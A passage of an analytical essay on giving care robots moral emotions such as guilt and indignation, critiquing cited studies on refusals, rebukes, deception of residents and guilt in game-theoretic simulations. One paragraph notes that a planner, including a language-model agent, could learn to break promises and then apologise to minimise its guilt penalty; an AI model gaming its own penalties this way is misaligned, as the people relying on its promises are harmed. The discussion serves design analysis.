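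With equal weights, the average is 0.12, so the program decides to slow down. If the emotion had been 0.9, the average would have been 0.08 and the program would have ignored the rule. Without the emotion, the other two factors average −0.33 and the program would set out to break the rule. Even when the program decides to comply, the resulting desire to slow down has a strength of only 0.29, compared with 0.9 for the driver's desire not to slow down. Another part of the program has to resolve that conflict.

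The fear formula has a flaw that would matter in a care home. It multiplies how bad each consequence is by its probability, then divides by the total probability. If there is only one possible consequence, the probability cancels out. A 25 percent chance of an accident gives the maximum fear of 1, and so would a 1 percent chance. A care robot using this formula would compute the same fear for a very unlikely fall as for a certain one.

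Criado and colleagues compared seven types of agent, one for each combination of the three factors, in 1,000 simulated runs. Agents that considered only emotion obeyed the most norms, partly because shame in the model can only favour obedience. Criado and colleagues advise against using these agents where every norm is very important, since they would follow nearly all of them. The advice makes sense for an assistant that is supposed to decide as its user would. In a care robot, however, following nearly all the important norms seems desirable, at least when they don't conflict.

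### Emotion as arbiter between ethical theories

*Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) proposes a more ambitious role for emotion. The robot would get recommendations from several ethical theories, and moral emotion would help it choose among them when they disagreed. Utilitarianism recommends whatever does the most good overall. Kant's theory recommends following absolute duties, such as the duty not to lie. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, each of which can give way to a more important one.

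In one test case, a robot teaches an older woman to sort pills. She keeps making mistakes and is getting frustrated. Should the robot tell her she is doing well? A utilitarian might say yes if the encouragement keeps her practising and somebody else checks the pills. A Kantian would say no, and a follower of Ross would weigh honesty against the duty to help her.

The paper isn't consistent about whose emotions should determine which theory the robot uses. Some passages refer to the robot's own moral emotional state and others to the emotions of the people it is dealing with. Neither seems a good basis for the choice. The woman's frustration is a reason to be gentle with her, and all three theories can take it into account, but it doesn't affect whether Kant was right about lying. If her frustration made the robot switch to a theory that permits false reassurance, the robot would be most likely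 to mislead her when she was struggling most, which is probably when the pills are in the wrong boxes.

Later in the project, Chen, Surendran and colleagues surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about two such cases, deceiving an adult who was sorting pills and deceiving a child who was playing Connect Four (*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, 2022). The experts answered separately for each of five ethical theories, which no longer included Ross's. When the adult had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row, the public's answers and those for four of the five theories were significantly less favourable to deceiving the adult than to deceiving the child. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only for the ethics of care, a theory that emphasises relationships and people's needs, and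 one such result in six comparisons could easily be chance.

Pill sorting is riskier than a board game, so the answers suggest that most of the theories already take the danger of a mistake into account. The less often the theories disagree, the less often an emotional arbiter is needed. However, the comparison was between tasks and didn't directly measure how often the theories disagreed.

The robot design that followed gives emotion a smaller role. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, somebody chooses the ethical theory in advance. The robot then classifies the person's performance as acceptable or poor and her mood as calm or frustrated, and looks up how survey respondents answered for that combination. It chooses between truth and deception at random, with probabilities taken from the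 survey. In the worked example, the robot makes a happy gesture to falsely encourage a calm person who has just made a mistake. Chen and colleagues leave moral emotions such as guilt and empathy for future work, so this version doesn't test the original idea.

### Whether guilt can be bought off

If the robot subtracts anticipated guilt from an option's value, a large enough benefit can outweigh the guilt. With a weight of 3 and an anticipated guilt of 2, breaking the promise subtracts 6 points, so the robot will break it for any job worth more than 12. A manager who valued clean corridors highly enough could get the robot to break every promise it made, because the robot would calculate its guilt correctly each time but the guilt would never be large enough to change its choice.

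Some benefits should outweigh guilt, though. If another resident is choking, the robot ought to break its promise, and it ought to give the purse with the heart medication to the paramedic. If nothing could outweigh guilt, the robot would choose wrongly in both cases. But if every kind of benefit counted against guilt, the robot could also break a promise in order to clean the floors. A designer could instead allow only some kinds of benefit to count, including the prevention of serious harm but not convenience or revenue. Somebody would have to classify the benefits honestly, since a manager could describe vacuuming as infection control.

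People can also lower the weight a robot gives to guilt. Criado and colleagues let users set the weights. This suits a route planner meant to decide as its user would, but a driver who dislikes the program's shame can set the weight on shame to zero. In a care home, the people who gain from broken promises shouldn't be able to change the weight on guilt without residents or their families knowing.

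The robot might even reduce its own anticipated guilt by planning to apologise. Suppose guilt lowers an option's score by 2 points an hour and would take ten hours to fade, but an apology would end it after one. A planner that adds up future guilt would subtract 20 points for breaking the promise without an apology and only 2 with one. It would learn to break promises and apologise promptly, and agents run by language models that plan to atone later raise the same problem. The solution is to calculate anticipated guilt as it would stand at the moment of the violation, without reducing it for amends the robot plans to make. The robot could still ask the resident beforehand whether she minds waiting, and if she agrees to wait, it wouldn't be breaking its promise.

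These fixes answer much of the objection, but they also make guilt less like an ordinary drawback. Once only certain benefits can outweigh guilt and planned amends can't reduce it, it becomes a partial constraint on what the robot may do.

### Counting the same harm twice

Anticipated guilt in the vacuuming example includes the harm to the resident. If the designer had already subtracted that harm when giving the job its 10 points, the robot would count it twice, and this can change the decision. For the unsteady resident, with a weight of 1.5, guilt that includes the harm is 4 and vacuuming scores 4, so the robot keeps its promise. Removing the harm lowers guilt to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and raises the score to 7.6, so the robot breaks the promise.

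Criado and colleagues avoid some of this by assigning different consequences to different factors. Fines belong to enforcement, while shame and the fear of an accident belong to emotion. But they set shame equal to the importance of the norm. If a robot already has a penalty for breaking important norms, adding this kind of shame would penalize it twice for the same thing.

A designer might count harm twice on purpose to make the robot cautious with frail residents. Giving harm to residents a higher weight would be clearer, because staff could then see how cautious the robot was and adjust the weight.

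A tidier solution is to count the harm once, as part of the outcome, and let anticipated guilt cover only the broken norm. Guilt then becomes *b* × *s*, the penalty for a violation from the first section multiplied by blame. It adds only sensitivity to blame, which a programmer could give the robot without mentioning emotion. The name "anticipated guilt" makes more sense if the robot really would have guilt afterwards and this guilt would lead it to apologise. Otherwise, the robot just has a penalty for breaking norms.

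### Choices that change with the robot's mood

An agent whose mood affects its decisions can treat identical situations differently. Pérez and colleagues intend this effect. They cite research in which people in a better mood were less interested in complying with norms, and they describe a euphoric driver who becomes more likely to go through a red light.

In the model by Taverner and colleagues, existing guilt can perversely lead an agent to break a norm. Suppose Agent A, the conscientious one, already feels guilty about something and has a mood of −0.75. Its score for obeying the speed limit falls to 0.47 and its score for speeding rises to 1.45, so it speeds. The formulas add its low mood to its strong tendency towards guilt, and the two nearly cancel out, so the agent predicts hardly any guilt about speeding. If speeding then kept its mood low, it would go on speeding.

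Defenders of these models can reply that people are inconsistent too. Pérez and colleagues want to simulate human societies, for example to predict how a crowd would react to a fire, and a simulation that ignored mood would be less accurate. Arkin and colleagues note that the same game with a child can evoke different emotions depending on how patient the parent is that day. But a care robot is there to look after people, so it has no reason to imitate a parent's varying patience. The same complaint applies to the random choice in the pill-sorting design, because a woman could get the truth about her pills in the morning and false encouragement in the afternoon even though nothing had changed.

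Some changes of this kind are consistent. If the robot has come back late twice this week, its guilt reflects evidence that it underestimates how long jobs take, and it should be more careful about accepting another. The designer can keep this effect and remove the others by calculating anticipated guilt from the facts about the action, not the robot's mood. Remaining guilt from earlier violations could raise the weight *k* for similar decisions but never lower it. Guilt about late returns would then make the robot more careful with its promises without affecting what it told anyone about her pills.

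### Guilt as a cost, a veto or a trigger for repair

A robot could refuse any action whose anticipated guilt is above a limit, instead of weighing that guilt against the action's benefits. With a limit of 3, the robot could vacuum while the steady resident waits (a guilt of 2) but not while the unsteady one does (a guilt of 4), however useful the vacuuming was. The adaptor also removes options, but it does so in response to harm that has already happened. A robot could also leave guilt out of the decision and use it only afterwards, to start making amends.

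| Situation | Guilt as a cost | Guilt as a veto | Guilt only as a trigger for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor needs vacuuming before a promised visit | Refuses unless the job is worth enough | Refuses if a delay is likely to do harm | Vacuums, then apologises |
| A visitor demands the purse | Refuses unless obeying is worth enough | Refuses | Hands it over, then tries to get it back |
| Another resident is choking | Helps | Helps only if the limit allows for good reasons | Helps, then explains the delay |

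A veto works well when a stranger asks for the purse, because refusing is nearly always right and rarely does much damage. The staff can list the exceptions, such as a paramedic or a daughter whom the resident has sent. A veto is less suitable for promises. If the robot has promised to be in two rooms at noon, both options may exceed the guilt limit, and a veto would then rule out both. Weighing the anticipated guilt instead lets the robot compare them, so it can go to the resident who would suffer more from waiting and send word to the other.

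No benefit can override a veto, but a low estimate of harm can prevent the veto from applying. The delay for the unsteady resident falls below the limit of 3 if the robot lowers its estimate of the harm from 3 to 1.7. The part of the program responsible for finishing the vacuuming therefore shouldn't also estimate how likely she is to fall.

Repair is the only one of these uses that helps a resident after the robot has let her down. It can't replace the others, because an apology is a poor substitute for returning on time, and getting a purse back from a thief may be impossible. But a penalty or a veto will sometimes fail, and the robot then needs to know what to do.

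Repair also shouldn't depend entirely on guilt. Suppose the robot kept a woman waiting because it was saving someone who was choking, and it had no chance to send word. Its guilt should be zero, so if it apologised only when guilty, it would say nothing to her. It would be better for the broken promise itself to trigger an explanation, even when the robot was right to break it, and for the amount of guilt to determine what else the robot owes her.

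## Indignation and the response to other people's violations

When the visitor orders the care robot to hand over the resident's purse, the robot hasn't done anything wrong. Anticipated guilt can stop it from obeying, but the visitor can still open the drawer and take the purse himself. To do anything about that, the robot needs a way to respond to other people's violations. Indignation leads people to respond to such violations, though not very reliably.

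### Six responses to the order

The mildest response is to ask a question, and the strongest is to get in the visitor's way. Suppose he turns out to be the resident's son, whom she has sent to fetch the purse. The robot's mistake then costs him more as its response gets stronger:

| Response | What the robot does | What happens to the innocent son |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks whether the resident sent him | He answers a question |
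| Decline | Refuses to hand over the purse | He has to find a nurse |
| Object | Explains that taking her purse without permission is wrong | He learns that the robot suspects him |
| Rebuke | Tells him that he should be ashamed of asking | He looks like a thief in front of his mother |
| Report | Tells the staff that he tried to take the purse | The staff may treat him as a thief |
| Intervene | Holds on to the purse or blocks the drawer | He may get hurt |

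The ranking is rough, because a quiet report to a nurse might embarrass a guilty visitor less than a rebuke would but have worse consequences for him later.

Some questions can do harm. If the robot asked which of two purses the visitor wanted, it would imply that it was willing to hand over either. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, warn about such effects, and Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, cite earlier work in which a robot shifted people's moral judgements by asking simple questions. The robot in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) avoids this problem: if someone tells it to destroy a notebook and there are two, it can explain that it may not destroy either. The care robot should likewise ask whether the resident agreed, rather than which purse the visitor means.

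Robots also need to be able to refuse commands. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues call this ability critical when a command would break a norm and could harm someone. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) had people rate a robot's replies to unsafe orders, such as an order to lift an overloaded crate. People trusted the robot most when it refused and offered a safe alternative, such as fetching a dolly. They found it more empathic when it said it was worried. By analogy, the care robot would do better to offer to fetch a nurse than to tell the visitor how it feels about the purse.

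### What indignation would add to a judgement

A robot could correctly judge the order to be wrong, refuse it, and go back to vacuuming while the visitor empties the drawer. Indignation could give the violation priority over the vacuuming, keep the robot from giving up, determine how strongly it responds, and show other people that something is wrong.

A designer can set a robot's priorities with a simple ranking, without an affective variable. If a violation in progress ranks above housekeeping and below a medical emergency, the robot will stop vacuuming when it detects a violation.

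Persistence matters a great deal in people, who get tired of refusing. But an order that was forbidden the first time is still forbidden the fifth time, and a robot can refuse it five times in exactly the same way, unless some part of its program gives weight to how the other person feels. Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation has such a part. Their simulated robot has a threshold for risk,

*τ* = *τ*₀ + *c*₁(1 − trust) + *c*₂(1 − *v*),

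limited to values between 0 and 1, where trust is how much the person trusts the robot and *v* is how pleasant the person's mood is. They intend distrust and bad moods to make the robot readier to refuse. If the robot refuses when the risk is above the threshold, however, a higher threshold makes it refuse less often. Suppose *τ*₀ and both weights are 0.5, and handing over the purse has a risk of 0.8. If trust and mood are both 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the robot refuses. If both are 0.2, the formula gives 1.3, which the limit reduces to 1, and the robot obeys. The visitor could get the purse by losing his temper.

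The simulation also includes a safer method, which removes obedience from the robot's options when the risk is high. This method eliminated unsafe compliance in Kuzmenko and Shvai's tests.

### Robots that protest

The main evidence that people respond to an upset robot comes from experiments that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz published in 2014. *When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, describes the design, which they reused in a follow-up a year later. Participants thought they were testing a speech interface on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They had to order it to knock down at least one of three towers of aluminium cans, and the experimenters told them that knocking down more was better. The robot had just finished building the red tower in front of them and had expressed pride in it.

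When a participant ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, it objected that it had just built the tower. After a second order it pleaded that it had worked really hard, and after a third it knelt, put its head in its hands and sobbed. After a fourth it shuffled over and obeyed. In 2014, about half of the participants who faced these protests left the red tower standing, whereas everyone in a group that met no protest had the robot knock it down. The effect didn't depend on whether the same robot had built the tower. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues found no significant difference between a humanoid robot and a non-humanoid one.

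The follow-up tested whether the voice was responsible. The robot protested aloud to 21 students, and another 21 read its protests on a laptop, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Eight people spared the red tower in the spoken version and 11 in the written one, but the difference was not significant. Briggs and colleagues suggest that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although more people in their study spared the tower when the protests were written.

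It's unclear how much of the effect was due to emotion. Of the people who held back and gave a reason, four of six in the spoken version mentioned the robot's emotional display, while ten of eleven in the written version mentioned its reluctance. The written protests worked about as well as the spoken ones, so a plain objection may be enough, but nobody tested the same objections without the pleading and the posture.

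The robot's behaviour was also closer to distress than to indignation, because it begged for a tower to be spared and then gave in. The participants lost very little by sparing the tower, whereas the visitor would have to give up a purse they want. Even so, roughly half of the people in these experiments ignored the protest. The care robot can protest as well as refuse, but it should not rely on the protest.

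### Moral reasons and practical ones

A robot that objects to an order has to give a reason, and it may have more than one if the order is both wrong and difficult. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), tested what people want to hear in such cases. In their videos, someone tells a Nao robot to push a cup onto a sleeping woman, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which makes nine orders. Each of the 97 participants saw three of the orders, watched four refusals of each, and picked the one they preferred.

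| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| None | 20 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |

Nearly nine in ten choices therefore included the moral reason. Giving the moral reason makes sense for the purse too, because a visitor who hears only that the robot can't open the drawer may offer to open it himself. The participants already knew what the robot could do, so they may have undervalued the practical reason.

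One participant liked the moral reason on its own because it showed "the most human emotion", although the robot had only said that the act would harm the woman. This comment fits Malle and Scheutz's expectation that people would look for caring in what a robot attends to. A robot may not need to display anger to seem concerned about the resident.

The severity of the act had little effect on which reasons people wanted the robot to mention. They gave much the same answers for hot coffee as for an empty cup, although they rated the coffee as considerably more wrong. This leaves open how harshly the robot should speak.

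### Politeness and harshness

Researchers call a response proportional when its harshness matches the severity of the violation. They often measure harshness using linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, which defines "face" as the public image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from interference. A rebuke threatens both because it expresses disapproval and tries to control what the other person does.

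Jackson, Wen and Williams tested proportionality with a case much like the purse. In their videos, a Pepper robot teaches two students to play Battleship. One student leaves, and the other asks the robot to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot answers with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or tells the student outright that asking is wrong. All 58 participants saw all four combinations of request and response.

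Both the request and the reply strongly affected whether people thought the robot was too harsh or not harsh enough. Jackson and colleagues also conclude that a badly matched reply makes the robot less likeable, but the evidence for this is weaker. A statistical model in which the request and the reply had separate effects on likeability fitted the data slightly better than one that also included an effect of the match between them. The rebuke did not make the request seem worse, since people's ratings of its seriousness depended on what the student had asked and hardly at all on how the robot replied.

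Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), compared four styles of reply. They repeated, with 200 people online, an experiment that Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had carried out in person with 31 students. A robot helps two people, Riley and Sam, to build circuits. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes an improper request that involves tampering with payment codes, cheating on the task, bullying Sam or playing a prank. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the wrongness of these requests at 6.5, 5.2, 5.2 and 3.6. They rated the replies as follows:

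| Style of reply | Harshness | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal, with apologies and appeals to rules | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar, as one of the group | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

People preferred the two direct styles. Mott and colleagues recommend blunt replies to violations with material consequences and formal replies to social violations, a policy they call bounded proportionality. This goes a little beyond their data, because they found evidence that a style's effectiveness did not depend on the violation, and inconclusive evidence on whether its appropriateness did. Formal replies also scored highest for appropriateness overall. In the purse case, the robot could reasonably tell the visitor, formally and clearly, that it may not give him someone else's property.

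Even the blunt replies averaged slightly on the polite side of the scale, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a harsh rebuke. But people considered every style too polite for the payment codes, which suggests that a robot could respond more strongly when the offence is serious.

Mott and colleagues also advise robots to avoid emotional language. They did not vary emotion separately from familiarity and indirectness, so this advice is partly a guess about why the familiar replies did badly. Perhaps people don't think a robot has the standing to talk to them like a friend. If so, they might also object to a robot that sounded personally outraged.

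### A formula for proportionality

A robot could choose its reply by giving each candidate a score. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a deliberately simple formula in order to find out what it leaves out. The score is the sum of a moral part and a social part:

moral part = Σ (|*S* − *Sᵢ*| − |*S* − *C*|)

social part = −Σ (*Iᵢ* × *F*).

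*S* is the true severity of the violation, *Sᵢ* is how severe observer *i* thinks it is, and *C* is the severity the reply conveys. *F* is how much the reply threatens the violator's face, and *Iᵢ* is how much the violator cares about looking good to observer *i*. Both sums cover everyone present, including the violator. The moral part rewards a reply for correcting people who underestimate the violation, and the social part penalizes it for embarrassing the violator.

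Suppose the true severity of demanding the purse is 8 out of 10, but the visitor thinks it is only 3. A nurse, who may or may not be in the room, knows it is 8. *I* is 0.5 for the visitor and 1 for the nurse. With some invented values for the replies, and the assumption that silence conveys a severity of zero, the scores are:

| Reply | *C* | *F* | Score, visitor alone | Score, nurse present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
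| Silence | 0 | 0 | −3 | −11 |
| Mild question | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Firm refusal | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Rebuke | 8 | 6 | 2 | −4 |

Silence ranks last in both cases, since it suggests that nothing is wrong. The robot rebukes the visitor when they are alone, but when the nurse is there it gives a firm refusal instead, because she has nothing to learn from a rebuke and her presence makes it more embarrassing. Wen and Williams also consider a penalty for dishonesty, which subtracts *β* × |*S* − *C*| for each observer. With *β* at 1, the firm refusal's score drops to −7.5 when the nurse is present, and the rebuke scores highest again. The robot's manner therefore depends on the value of *β*, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

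The formula treats all observers alike, but the resident has more at stake than the others. Wen and Williams point out that victims may want the violator to hear criticism, or may resent it when someone else speaks for them and makes them look helpless. If the resident is able to tell the visitor to leave her purse alone, the robot should give her the chance to do so.

Embarrassment probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of onlookers either. Losing face in front of 12 people is much worse than in front of two, but losing face in front of 112 is hardly worse than in front of 102. Some embarrassment may also do good. Wen and Williams mention the Confucian idea that a rebuke can help someone cultivate a "heart of shame", and the possibility that people remember a harsh lesson better. But a robot that gave much weight to these benefits might look for chances to shame people in public.

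Wen and Williams suggest estimating *I* from the hierarchy or balance of power between the violator and each observer. This could lead to unequal treatment. If a manager has more to lose than a cleaner when the staff are watching, a robot following the formula would reply more gently to the manager for the same theft. A designer could avoid this by giving everyone the same *I*, but the robot would then ignore real differences in how much a rebuke hurts.

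### Speaking up and keeping quiet

A robot might speak up about a violation because silence seems to condone it, and because people appear to like robots that object. Magnus Söderlund, a marketing professor at the Stockholm School of Economics, describes two experiments on a blog of the Hanken School of Economics. In one, an office employee claims to be preparing a sales presentation while he watches porn on his laptop. In the other, he coughs on a shared bowl of fruit. A service robot either condemns him or doesn't understand that he is doing anything wrong. People who watched the robot condemn him evaluated it more positively and thought it provided better service, though Söderlund had half expected them to find it eerie.

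The two versions of the robot differed in what they understood as well as in what they said, so viewers may have preferred one for its intelligence. The viewers were also watching the robot criticise someone else, an employee, who might have rated it differently. *Extending the Moral Template for Service Robots* (Söderlund, 2026) later found that people evaluate a robot more favourably when its moral judgements resemble their own. Almost everyone objects to coughing on shared fruit, but relatives may disagree about whether it is wrong for a daughter to take money from her mother's purse to pay her mother's bills. A rebuke from the robot would please some of them and offend others.

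A robot will also make mistakes about facts. Suppose it hears 100 requests for residents' belongings in a year, of which 95 are permitted. If it rebukes people for 90 percent of the improper requests and 10 percent of the permitted ones, it will give 4.5 correct rebukes and 9.5 mistaken ones on average. About two-thirds of the people it rebukes will have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to start with a question, which does almost no harm to an innocent person.

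A robot's mistakes might affect some groups more than others. If it recognises some faces or accents better than others, it would more often mistake certain residents' relatives for strangers. About 15 of the participants in Mott and colleagues' experiment asked about the values and possible biases that the robot's creators had built into it. A rebuke from a robot that controls somebody's pay is also a threat, and other participants asked whether the robot had authority over the people it worked with and whether it could punish them.

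About 20 participants mentioned the robot's data collection, and some wanted to know whether it would report what it saw. Reporting can itself be a violation. Hanken's *The human-to-robot service encounter* describes a study in which a robot counsellor told a manager what an employee had confided. Viewers considered this a breach of privacy, just as they did when a human counsellor did the same. *Service robots and artificial morality* found that people evaluated a robot less favourably after it had violated someone's privacy. The care robot should report an attempt to take a purse, because the resident needs protection and the staff are responsible for her. It shouldn't report that a nurse complained about her boss. The staff should know beforehand which events it reports.

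Once a visitor is angry, a stronger response may make things worse. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 24 participants judged impolite robots negatively, though they thought the impoliteness was fairer if the human had been impolite first. The robot still shouldn't answer rudeness with rudeness when a frail resident is in the room, because fairness between the robot and the visitor is not very important then. It should stay calm and call someone. It should probably not intervene physically beyond keeping hold of a purse it already has, and it should let go if the visitor pulls hard enough to hurt himself or the resident.

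These dangers mostly concern rebukes, reports and physical intervention. A robot can avoid seeming to condone the act by doing much less, since a clear refusal with a moral reason already shows that it considers the act wrong. It can therefore be slow to accuse people without ever staying silent.

### Severity or an affective variable

The robot could set the strength of its response directly from the severity of the violation. Alternatively, each violation could raise a variable for indignation, and the robot could respond to the level of that variable. *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach* (2025) describes a robot with a similar variable for dislike. Unwelcome physical approaches raise the variable, which falls over time. When it exceeds the robot's tolerance, the robot avoids the person, which can include pushing them away. The designers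 have not yet evaluated the model, and they warn that contact must be painless and that rejection by a familiar robot could shock people.

Dislike of this kind is closer to personal anger, but indignation could work the same way. Suppose each demand for the purse adds 4 points, and half of the total fades before the next demand. The robot objects when the total is above 3, rebukes above 5 and calls a nurse above 6.5. If the visitor demands the purse three times, the total goes from 4 to 6 to 7, so the robot objects, then rebukes him, then calls a nurse. This seems like a sensible way to escalate.

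But then the resident's daughter comes in and asks for the purse. Half of the 7 points remain, her request adds 4, and at 7.5 the robot immediately calls a nurse to deal with her. Human anger spills over onto other people in a similar way. If the robot keeps a separate total for each person, it still escalates with the visitor, but the daughter's total is only 4. One of Mott and colleagues' participants similarly wanted a harsher reply if Riley had a history of improper requests and a politer one otherwise.

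Another weakness of using a single number for indignation is that it depends on blame. Suppose the person taking the purse is a neighbour with dementia who thinks it is hers. She isn't to blame, so the robot's indignation is zero, and if its response depended only on indignation, it would let her walk away with the purse. The designer should therefore base how quickly the robot gets help on what the resident stands to lose, and how sternly it speaks on how much the other person is to blame. The robot would then call a nurse promptly and speak kindly to the neighbour. With a visitor who angrily demanded an empty purse, it could be stern without treating the matter as an emergency.

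A running total for each person is still useful, because some offences are serious only in combination. If a visitor belittles the resident a little every day, no single remark may be severe enough for the robot to mention, but a month of them would be. The robot could keep a detailed record of the remarks instead, but that would involve more surveillance. A total that fades stores less about people and lets the robot eventually forgive them, which is an advantage of something like an emotion. However, the visitor can't dispute a number that contains no account of what he did. The robot could use the fading total to decide when to raise the matter with the resident, and make a record for the staff only if she wants one or is in danger.

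## What a robot's guilt does to cooperation and trust

A person's guilt also affects other people, who may forgive the guilty person sooner, trust them with another promise, or notice that they are easy to take advantage of. A care robot's guilt could have any of these effects. The evidence comes mostly from simulated populations and from games that people play with computer partners.

### Guilt as a self-imposed cost

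Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when agents copy whoever is doing well. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; journal version *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, 2025) applies it to guilt. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent that cooperates loses *c* points and its partner gains *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, two cooperators gain 1 point each and two defectors gain nothing. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 1.

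Guilt in this model is a penalty, *γ*, that an agent imposes on itself after defecting. It doesn't compensate anyone, so the partner benefits only if the guilty agent then starts to cooperate. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes a more general version, in which guilt rises by 1 with each wrong, and once it reaches a threshold the agent can act to relieve it. Cimpeanu and colleagues use only the extreme thresholds, so some agents become guilty after one defection and the others never do.

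Non-social guilt follows every defection by the agent. Social guilt follows only if the partner also has guilt about defecting, and checking this reduces the agent's payoff by an extra *γ*ₛ. Agents with either kind of guilt start by defecting, then either switch to cooperating or accept the lower payoff and keep defecting, which makes four strategies. Agents without guilt add two more, always cooperating and always defecting.

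Over ten rounds, with *γ* at 2 and *γ*ₛ at 0.1, the agents that switch would score as follows against each other and against a defector without guilt:

| Agent | Against a defector without guilt | Against non-social guilt | Against social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector without guilt | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt | −11 | 7 | 7 |
| Social guilt | −1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

(These scores follow the definitions of the strategies. The payoff table in the journal version also charges non-social guilt for checking, which contradicts its definition.)

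The agent with non-social guilt loses 11 points to the defector because it punishes itself for the first round and then cooperates for nine rounds with a partner that never does. The agent with social guilt checks its partner for guilt, finds none, and keeps defecting, so it loses only the points deducted for checking.

But social guilt isn't safe either. Once most agents have it, non-social guilt does slightly better because it saves the cost of checking. Defectors can then exploit the agents that no longer check, and after that social guilt can spread again. Social guilt has the advantage over defectors without guilt if

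*γ* + (Ω + 1)*γ*ₛ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*),

where Ω is the number of rounds. In the example, this means *γ* + 11*γ*ₛ < 9. If checking costs 0.1, guilt can cost almost 8 points, but if checking costs 0.5, guilt has to cost less than 3.5.

Guilt can also be too weak. If an agent loses less by feeling guilty than by cooperating, it does better to accept the guilt and defect again. The care robot had the same problem when a manager valued clean corridors so highly that the robot's guilt never changed its choice.

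Which kind of guilt survives depends on who meets whom:

| Population | Social guilt | Non-social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, all of which meet each other | Survives if checking is cheap, and does best when guilt costs about as much as cooperating | Dies out |
| 900 agents on a grid, with four neighbours each | With *b* at 2 and cheap checking, dominates when guilt costs between about 1 and 8 | Sometimes survives if checking has a cost |
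| 1,000 agents in a network where a few have very many links | Much as on the grid when *b* is 2 | Common at all the costs tested when *b* is 4 |

On the grid and in the network, guilty agents can form clusters in which they mostly meet each other, which protects them from defectors. When cooperation was more valuable (*b* = 4), agents that always cooperated and had no guilt took over much of the grid. In this model, guilt therefore helps cooperation under some conditions but isn't always necessary for it.

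### Other agents' emotions as sanctions

An agent with little guilt of its own may still respond to other agents' displeasure. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) simulates 400 agents that need food from a shop with room for only eight at a time. Each agent loses a point of health at every step and dies when its health reaches zero. The norm is to queue, but a hungry agent can push in.

Agents that see someone jump the queue react with a negative emotion, which Tzeng and colleagues interpret as anger or disdain, and this reaction triggers something like shame or guilt in the queue-jumper. Agents react positively to those who keep their place. When a Noe agent decides whether to jump the queue, it considers its past experience of keeping and breaking the norm, its own emotional state, the emotions of those around it and the likely outcome.

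The simulation compared this society with three others. In one, agents always obeyed the norm. In another, they pushed in whenever they couldn't get food. In the last, they learned from direct rewards and penalties, without emotion. The results are averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps:

| Society | Norm kept | Deaths | Average health | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
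| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Sanctions without emotion | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe agents learned to queue after about 100 steps, while the agents with unemotional sanctions took about 1,500. Their society had the best health and the shortest wait only because so many members died, which left more food for the rest.

Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions work better when combined with emotion. However, the Noe agents also considered the consequences of their actions. The agents with unemotional sanctions did not, and Tzeng and colleagues themselves attribute the deaths to this. A fairer comparison would have included agents that considered consequences but had no emotions. The obedient agents, which had no emotions, also did about as well as the Noe agents. If a designer can program a robot to queue, there is therefore little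 reason to make it feel ashamed of pushing in.

Tzeng (2022) adds a simulated pandemic in *Engineering Normative and Cognitive Agents with Emotions and Values*, a three-page summary of doctoral research for the AAMAS conference. The agents learn by reinforcement, and their reward depends partly on what other agents' emotions reveal about the norms. Tzeng reports that this encouraged cooperation and helped to enforce norms, but gives no figures. The idea could help a care robot discover norms that nobody programmed, such as not vacuuming during a resident's favourite show. It would work less well for norms that residents are too polite to enforce.

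### Regret and joy on a virtual face

de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, studied how people react when a machine looks sorry. They had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for lottery tickets. Participants believed their partner was either a person or an autonomous machine, but it was always a computer program that defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

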